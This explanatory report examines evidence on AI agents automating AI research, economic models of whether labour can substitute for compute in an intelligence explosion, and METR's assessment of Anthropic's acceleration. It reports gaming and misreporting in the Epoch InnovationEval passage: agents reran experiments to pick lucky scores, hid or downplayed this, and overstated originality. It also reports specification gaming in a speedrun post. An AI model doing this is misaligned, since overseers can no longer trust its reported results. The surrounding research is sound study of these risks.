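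Amdahl's law explains why a 23% speed-up in one operation cut total training time by only 1%. An operation that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time, so this one must have accounted for only about 5% of the total. Even with a bigger search or a better idea for the tiles, speeding it up could not have saved more than that 5%.

Anthropic has reported much larger speed-ups from a test in which Claude optimizes code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it is not a real-world training speed-up. Google's engineers had already worked hard on the code that AlphaEvolve improved, which left far less room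 for improvement. Comparing Claude models with each other is more informative than comparing them with AlphaEvolve, because they were all given the same test.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small randomised trial in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, which is 1.8 times as fast.

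Vals AI's *RSI Index* includes a task that tests how much a better agent can do with the same hardware. Each agent has one H100 for 24 hours to compress a dataset as far as it can. The score is the total size of the compressed data and the program that unpacks it, in bits per byte of the original, so lower is better. The program must reproduce every byte.

| Agent's model | Bits per byte | Cost of the run |
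|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.2505 | $443 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.3120 | $455 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.3476 | $113 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.3560 | $274 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.3748 | $113 |

Fable 5.2 came within 0.6% of the 1.2435 scored by the reference program, an existing neural-network compressor called NNCP. It did clearly better than Opus 5.5 for slightly less money. The hardware and the time limit held every agent back to some degree, but they can't be the reason the agents' results differed.

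Newer models also seem to bring more original ideas. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a contest to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible. According to the post, two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, got most of their gains by shortening the training schedule, which they cut in every run from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9.0 and 9.75. Fable introduced a new idea. As the title indicates, it also excelled at specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose.

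### Open research questions

A research question is harder to automate than a speed contest because somebody has to decide what to try and what would count as an answer. Anthropic has had one striking success with *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The question matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

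The project measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

gap recovered = (method's score − weak model's score) / (ceiling − weak model's score)

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a weak model with about half a billion parameters supervised a strong model with about 4 billion. The performance gap is the difference between the weak model's score and the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its supervisor, and 1 if the poor supervision does no harm. Two researchers spent seven days on four promising methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap. In five further days, the agents recovered 97%, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000 for the language models and training runs.

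The agents had much more working time than the people. Two researchers working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112 hours. Still, $18,000 is a modest price for such a large improvement, and the agents designed every experiment themselves, although people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The more serious weakness is that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents had already reached 97% on the small test, so more compute there had little room to improve the result. Finding a method that works on large models would require trials on larger models, which cost far more.

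Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, got a much worse result with a different question. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test of whether an agent can invent a training method as good as a recent human one it has never seen. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 GPU-hours each, without internet access.

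By a generous count, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the gain that SDPO gives over the existing method, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch compared training runs of similar duration and left out gains that broke the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods available to the model. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

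Both agents also wrote misleading accounts of their work. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest results. If a method's true score is 50 and chance varies each run's score with a standard deviation of 1, the best of ten runs will average about 51.5, even though the method hasn't improved. The agents' transcripts show that they understood this at the time. Fable 5 noted that its extra runs were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its extra runs out entirely. Both agents also overstated the originality of their methods. A developer using such agents would have to check every result, which would take up some of the time that automation is supposed to save.

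Owen and Bye then tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra did best, using a partial reconstruction of SDPO that it did not acknowledge. Claude Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original result. Limited compute may have contributed to these failures, since a larger budget would have allowed more attempts. But execution was at least part of the problem, because the first two agents used some of their compute on reruns and the newer ones fell short even though they had the main idea.

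In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents less guidance. They took one question from each of two unpublished papers and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to produce a paper fit for a leading conference. One question was about the personas language models adopt and whether people can control them. The other was how to detect when data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own language-model use and further credit for GPUs. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

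They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but they dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could exist.

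The agents also failed to use good advice. They sent their drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than designing a better experiment.

Lack of compute does not explain this well. Both agents finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent. The original authors used much more time and many more GPU-hours, but their objections were about the choice of experiments and data, not the number of experiments. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a separate study of automated research, also concludes that compute is not the bottleneck. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent did use up its $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of the money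 on one hypothesis after another and had little left to test its best candidate properly.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the submissions. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. The team published the reviews and the agents' logs so others can check its interpretation. It could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. The same limits may have lowered Fable 5's score in Epoch's test.

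Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of the kind Epoch saw. Their agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. The choice of model alone can't explain the difference, because GPT-5.6 Sol inflated its score in Epoch's test but reported an honest negative result in the other study. The difference may have arisen because Epoch gave the model a number to raise, and repeating a run can raise a number but does little for a paper's argument.

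### Cheap trials and clear scores

Agents have done best where a trial takes little compute and a program can score it reliably. Running many trials makes up for poor judgement. If only one proposal in 100 is good, an agent that runs ten trials has about a 10% chance of finding one, while an agent that runs 160 has an 80% chance. That advantage disappears if the agent can't recognise a good proposal.

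Trials that take little compute can be repeated many times, which also makes the score more reliable. The image-classifier contest ran each solution 200 times, which reduces the random error in the average by a factor of about 14, so luck has little influence on the ranking. A developer could not afford to repeat a large training run 200 times, so a small improvement is harder to distinguish from chance, and an agent can more easily exaggerate its results.

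InnovationEval's agents did badly even though they had a numerical score. The weak-to-strong agents also had a numerical score, along with small models and a baseline that left most of the gap open. Epoch's agents had to improve on a method that was already strong. Agents in the conference-paper study had only reviews to guide them, with no score. These experiments differ in too many ways, including the models used, to show how much each factor matters. Newer models may also do better on both kinds of task.

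How much this slows AI development depends on how much of the work needs judgement that no program can score. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental: developers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. Anthropic has tried to measure Claude's judgement, using 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn. Another copy of Claude, which was given the outcome of each session, rated Mythos Preview's suggested next step above the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

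## Whether more research effort can replace compute

If agents' judgement catches up with their coding, a company will be able to add research labour by running more copies of them, but it won't be able to add chips nearly as fast. How much research speeds up will then depend on how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Good researchers waste fewer runs and learn more from small models, but they may eventually have more promising ideas than they have chips to test.

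Economists focus on an extreme case, the software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve the algorithms, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers improve the algorithms faster still. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out the conditions for such an explosion and makes a first attempt to measure how well labour replaces compute in AI research.

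### Combining compute and labour

Whitfill and Wu start with an equation for the speed at which algorithms improve:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, meaning how much they achieve with a given amount of compute, and dA/dt is the rate at which A rises. K is research compute, and L is research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it. F combines K and L into a single quantity, research effort.

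The other symbols are constants. θ sets the overall productivity of research. λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work when many work at once. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort brings only twice the progress. φ describes how past progress affects further progress. When φ is exactly 1, a constant effort improves algorithms by a constant percentage each year. When φ is below 1, each further percentage point takes more effort than the last, and when it is above 1, each takes less.

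For F, Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula from economics:

F(K, L) = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input puts a ceiling on effort. At σ = 0 a company needs them in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs one driver per car. At σ = 1 the formula turns into K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

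Take a compute weight of 0.45, and choose units so that compute, labour and effort all start at 1. The company then gets ten times the labour and no more compute. If σ = 1, effort rises to 10^0.55, or about 3.5. If σ is about 0.71, then ρ = −0.4 and effort rises to

(0.45 + 0.55 × 10^(−0.4))^(−2.5) ≈ 2.7

Adding still more labour shrinks the second term towards zero, so effort can never exceed 0.45^(−2.5), or about 7.4. The same calculation for other values gives:

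| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 12.6 | 45 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 5.1 | 41 | 380 | no limit |

Whether σ is 0.71 or 1 makes only a modest difference with ten times the labour, but a more than sevenfold difference with a thousand times.

### When growth runs away

Suppose now that somebody builds an AI system that can fully replace a human researcher and needs *c* units of compute to run. If the company has an amount K_inf of compute for running such systems, its total research labour is

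L = H + A × K_inf / c

where H is the human staff. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies, so L grows with A, and a larger L makes A grow faster. Holding all the hardware fixed, Whitfill and Wu find that growth becomes explosive under these conditions:

| σ | Condition for runaway growth |
|---|---|
| below 1 | φ > 1 |
| equal to 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

When σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort, and as effort nears that ceiling, more AI researchers add almost nothing. Growth can then become explosive only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. But in that case a fixed team of humans would eventually have caused explosive growth without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. When σ is 1, extra labour always helps, though fixed compute reduces its effect. When σ is above 1, research effort eventually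 depends almost entirely on labour, and fixed compute no longer holds it back.

The value of σ alone can decide whether growth runs away. Suppose φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.45. If σ is above 1, the sum is 1.2 and growth runs away. If σ equals 1, the sum is 0.84 and growth dies down. If σ is below 1, φ would have to more than double for growth to run away. But these conditions concern the long run, and even with σ at 0.71, research could speed up for a while and become several times faster before it reached the ceiling.

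### Measuring σ from what companies buy

A company's response to prices shows how easily it can swap one input for another. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers, a company that minimises its costs will use 10^σ times as much compute per researcher. With σ = 1, that leaves the split of its budget unchanged. With a higher σ, compute takes a growing share of the budget, and with a lower σ, a shrinking one. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted

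ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. That gives 27 firm-years, each of them one company in one year. The estimate was σ = 2.58, which would make labour an excellent replacement for compute.

As frontier models grow, the experiments that developers need to run may have to grow too. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute, times a constant for how much it can learn from smaller runs. This gave a σ of −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, a σ of zero means that a company with more researchers but no more experiments would make no extra progress.

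The two estimates disagree because the prices they use moved in opposite directions. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it could replace staff. But frontier models grew so quickly that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still devoted a growing share of their money to them, which suggests that they had no good substitute for experiments.

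It isn't obvious which count is right. The direct count has better data, but if raw compute were what mattered, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed σ, and σ changed enormously.

Both estimates are uncertain, partly because the data are rough. The headcounts include sales and operations staff. Whitfill and Wu filled gaps in the wage data from job advertisements and salary websites, and they partly guessed which chips each company used. Allowing for such errors, they put the standard error at 0.66 for the direct estimate of 2.58 and at 0.42 for the near-frontier estimate of −0.10. The 95% confidence interval for the near-frontier estimate therefore extends up to a σ of about 0.7. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, the direct estimate fell to 1.49, too imprecise to distinguish from 1. When they calculated compute prices differently, it fell to 0.89. They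 describe these results as qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 would make compute and labour complements. The near-frontier estimate varied less, staying between −0.77 and 0.13 in every version.

The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the near-frontier estimate badly wrong.

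Epoch AI published its own estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending in October 2025, based partly on the same figures. OpenAI had reported $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for serving users and $1 billion for research compute. But the research figure was an accounting charge that spread the cost over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which would put the full research cost at $2 billion, or two-thirds of the training cost. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates research from training, so Epoch combined them into $5 billion of research and development.

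Only about a tenth of that $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made the same estimate for two Chinese companies that had just gone public. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Whitfill and Wu took their training figures from a list of known models, which omits most of this work. OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development as on final runs, rather than a third as much. Some of that money paid for idle chip time, since experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs.

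This may be a smaller problem than it seems. If research compute were always nine times training compute, every K in the data would be too small by the same factor, which would change the regression's constant but not σ. Whitfill and Wu also allow for lasting differences between companies, so their σ is wrong only if the ratio changed over time. No company has published figures that would show whether it did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

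### The argument that compute binds

Sceptics of an intelligence explosion point out that machine learning is an experimental science, so researchers have to try an idea to know whether it works. Better planning gets more out of each run, but once a company has removed the waste, it can go no faster on the same chips. Progress then slows, because the easy discoveries come first and the later ones need more experiments.

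Researchers at Epoch AI made this argument in terms of σ. They said they knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they cited an estimate of 0.7 by the economists Oberfield and Raval for the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing. They argued that at that value, an explosion would stop before software became ten times as efficient. Tom Davidson, who quotes and answers them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), could not tell where the figure of ten came from. But with equal weights on compute and labour, the formula does limit research to about six times today's speed.

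AI labour also uses chips that could have run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

Compute can also limit how much a company gains from the ideas it already has. In experiments, Gundlach and colleagues found that switching to Transformers saved more compute in larger models. Epoch AI similarly found that three improvements that work at any scale together reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 3.5, even in a small model. It found that improvements that depend on scale can reduce compute by a factor of 10 to 50 or more, but only for developers with enough compute to use them.

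Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is the model's capability, T is its training compute and A is the quality of its algorithms. Better algorithms raise C while A is smaller than T, but once A passes T, C stays at T² however good the algorithms become. Automated researchers could then produce much better algorithms with no benefit until their company built more data centres.

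Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason why the danger may be smaller. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because companies kept making their runs larger. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, calls the argument suggestive and the evidence for it shaky. Much of the measured progress may have come from better data rather than better algorithms.

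Data could become a bottleneck too. Ege Erdil, also writing for Epoch AI, rejects the idea of a software-only explosion mainly because progress needs experimental compute and real-world data, and AI researchers can't produce either just by thinking.

### Davidson's reply

Davidson thinks that estimates from factories are weak evidence about AI research. Economists typically measured σ where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands. They also measured the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast, though eight guesses are thin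 evidence.

Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms gradually reorganise around whatever they have plenty of, which might take a factory years. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise their research in days or weeks, which would bring σ close to 1 almost at once. But they could reorganise that quickly only if they could find a better way to do research without first running many slow experiments.

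Davidson then works out what the economic estimates would imply about the fastest possible research, with equal weights on compute and labour:

| σ | Maximum speed-up with unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.87 | 102 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 1 | no limit |

Most of the economic estimates fall in the upper part of the table. Davidson finds a maximum below 10 implausible and even one below 30 doubtful, because unlimited brilliant researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failures early and optimise every piece of software. A washing-machine factory has few comparable opportunities. Davidson therefore puts σ between 0.83 and 1. This estimate relies on intuition about what such researchers could do, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low maximum.

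A more fundamental objection is that better algorithms also make experiments cheaper. If a company needs half as much compute to train a model of a given ability, it can run twice as many experiments with such models. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, A would then multiply compute as well as labour. Because doubling both inputs doubles F, the equation becomes

dA/dt = θ × A^(φ + λ) × F(K, L)^λ

where K and L now stand for the fixed stocks of compute, and the human staff is small enough to ignore. Growth runs away if φ + λ is above 1, whatever the value of σ. If Davidson is right about this, compute and labour could be strong complements and still allow an explosion.

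The objection fails if researchers have to keep testing near the frontier. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for both experiments and final training runs, so if a company uses the gain to build a more capable frontier model, the number of near-frontier experiments it can run stays the same. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller runs, though this works for some changes and misleads for others. Davidson also notes that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer near-frontier experiments have been possible over the past ten years, yet algorithms have kept improving.

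If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of that steady improvement came from using a few old ideas at larger scales, so it shows little about how well researchers manage with fewer large experiments. The field also gained many more researchers over the same period.

Finally, Davidson argues that a compute bottleneck would prevent an explosion only if a company could find no way around it. The company might extrapolate from small experiments, improve the software around its models, or use its models to make better training data.

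Davidson still treats compute as a possible constraint. If labour and compute have equal weights, a thousand times the labour would make research about 10 times as fast with σ at 0.83 and 32 times as fast with σ at 1. A hundred thousand times the labour would make it about 20 and 316 times as fast, respectively. A bottleneck of this kind would slow research mainly late in an explosion, after AI had already advanced a long way. Davidson tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that better algorithms could provide the equivalent of at least 100,000 times as much training compute within a year on existing hardware.

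### Diminishing returns

Even if labour could replace compute completely, self-improvement would die down if ideas became harder to find faster than AI became better at finding them. When σ is above 1 and φ below 1, the condition φ + λ > 1 is the same as

λ / (1 − φ) > 1

The left side is the return to research. It is easier to estimate than φ or λ alone because, when algorithms improve at a steady rate, it equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. If effort and efficiency both triple every year, the return is 1.

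In March 2025, Forethought used the number of researchers to represent effort and found that software was probably improving faster than effort was growing, which would put the return above 1. But estimates of software progress vary widely. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. If effort triples every year, that range implies a return between 0.6 and 3.6, with a central estimate of 2.1.

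The required return is higher when compute is fixed. If σ = 1, the return has to exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 1.8 for a compute weight, γ, of 0.45. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models went to researchers' salaries. If compute accounts for the rest, γ is about two-thirds and the return has to exceed 3. Ho's central estimate is above 1.8 but below 3. Davidson considers the returns comfortably high enough when σ = 1, but these numbers leave a good deal of doubt.

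Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how strong the feedback is today. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They assumed a return to research of 1 and estimated that each one-unit increase in ln A adds about 6.5 points to the index. For progress to keep accelerating without growth in other inputs, each extra point must then raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

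Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no effect on their productivity, the gain is ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point. The feedback would therefore have to be nearly twice as strong to sustain acceleration.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Naam (2026) draws on the same model but is more sceptical, estimating that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Naam argues that AI's impressive contributions to research run into sharply diminishing returns, that maintaining the pace has taken exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing.

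If the rest of the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues stayed the same, Naam's range would correspond to a productivity gain of about 1.3 to 1.6 times over those 16 points. The two figures differ because Cunningham and colleagues used a fourfold gain, which they themselves think is very likely too high, and because research speeds up less than coding does, since coding is only part of the work (Amdahl's law).

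The calculation could also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. With Ho's tenfold figure and the same growth in effort, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, and 9% would be enough. The gain per point also seems to be rising as models improve. In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Naam also expects very fast progress and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

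Lambert's argument that self-improvement will be "lossy" depends less on growth rates. An explosion would require each improved model to bring a bigger improvement than the last, without the process losing efficiency, and Lambert expects friction to prevent this. As a company puts more agents on a problem, more of their work repeats what others have done, which corresponds to a low λ in Whitfill and Wu's equation. Agents are good at improving one score at a time, but the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. Lambert says more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training is getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else.

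Lambert also borrows the "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Allen's evidence included a fall in patents per person since the nineteenth century. That trend is a poor guide to a field where efficiency has been improving several-fold a year. Lambert's point about friction has better support. When METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run.

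Some kinds of progress also have a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes such optimisation as work that never ends, because the hardware and the models keep changing, but that always has a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which progress speeds up while AI improves the parts of training that are easy to measure, then stalls until AI learns to improve the rest.

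Each round of self-improvement also takes time. According to Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time per generation rapidly approaches zero. If successive generations took six months, three months, six weeks and so on, infinitely many would fit into a year. If each needed at least a month for training and testing, at most 12 would. Growth could still be faster than exponential, so this limit doesn't remove concerns about what could happen in that year.

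The strongest reply to the argument from diminishing returns is that hardware need not stay fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes two further kinds of feedback: progress in one field of research helps the others, and a richer economy pays for more research. In a simple simulation with fully automated software research and only 5% automation elsewhere, growth became explosive within six years. In the model, bottlenecks do not prevent this if tasks are automated fast enough. But this explosion would not come from software alone, and six years would leave much more time to respond than the few months that some people fear.

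### Experiments that could settle it

Better data from the companies would help with much of this. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems, and how that division changes over time. Researchers could then use these figures instead of assuming that research compute is always a third of training compute. But the figures would not show what happens when a company has far more labour per chip than any has had before.

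The most direct test would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Whitfill and Wu plan to run such trials. A trial with human researchers and large clusters would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents as the labour. Their cheapest proposal is a survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Doubling both would double effort, so if managers expected less than twice the progress, the shortfall would indicate how much duplication reduces the gains.

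The survey could reveal whether σ is close to zero, but it would struggle to separate the other values in the debate. With a compute weight of 0.45, doubling labour alone raises effort by a factor of 1.43 if σ is 0.71, 1.46 if it is 1, and 1.52 if it is 2.58, and managers cannot guess precisely enough to tell these apart. A trial with agents could give one team ten times as much labour as another on the same number of chips. The predicted factors would then be further apart, at 2.7, 3.5 and 5.1.

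## What Anthropic's recent speed-up says about the compute limit

The past year at Anthropic resembles an uncontrolled trial of how much labour and compute each matter to AI research, and nobody has run a controlled one. Claude now does so much of the work that the company's research labour has grown far faster than hiring alone would allow. If a shortage of compute strictly limited research, Anthropic's models should have kept improving at about the old pace, but their improvement seems to have sped up. The dispute is over whether extra labour alone caused the speed-up or whether the researchers also got many more chips.

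### METR's assessment

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

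The team did not try Anthropic's unreleased models, but it saw their benchmark scores and the dates when most employees gained access to them. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public still has the previous generation.

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index jointly estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. The pace of progress is the number of points a company's models gain per year.

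In the main analysis, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and that date. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how difficulty is spread across tasks, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The estimate depends on these assumptions partly because Anthropic's models now solve nearly everything in some benchmarks. When a score rises from 95% to 98%, the number of points gained depends on how hard the last few questions are.

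Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gives two possible reasons: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

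METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. It thinks other factors played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a comment thread begun in 2024 that now covers METR's findings, offers a more sceptical reading. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Perhaps Anthropic got the same boost a year later. That would explain why each company sped up once, and why the industry isn't now moving at four times its original pace. This explanation fits METR's view of late 2025 better than its view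 of October 2026, but outsiders can't see much of the evidence that led METR to credit AI with the later progress.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The company said these details could help other developers go faster. Publishing all of the evidence might not settle the argument, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

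METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (Barlark, 2026), an article by an AI system, reports that METR saw no significant bottleneck in research compute over the next twelve months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the forecast.

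None of this rules out the possibility that research compute grew faster than before. A company could keep growing its training runs at the same rate while giving its researchers far more chips for experiments. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check midway.

### Anthropic's own estimates

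Anthropic's estimates rose during 2026. In April the company reported that Mythos Preview had made its staff about four times as productive. It added that doubling overall progress this way would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt disputes both figures. He guessed that the true gain was then closer to 1.5-fold, but that a gain of about fivefold would be enough to double progress.

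Anthropic's August risk report put the research speed-up at less than twofold. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less sure of this because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

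Mowshowitz reports that the documents Anthropic published with two later models gave figures of at least 1.5 and about 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher mainly because it includes newer internal models.

The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that, to meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI doing AI research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible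 that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

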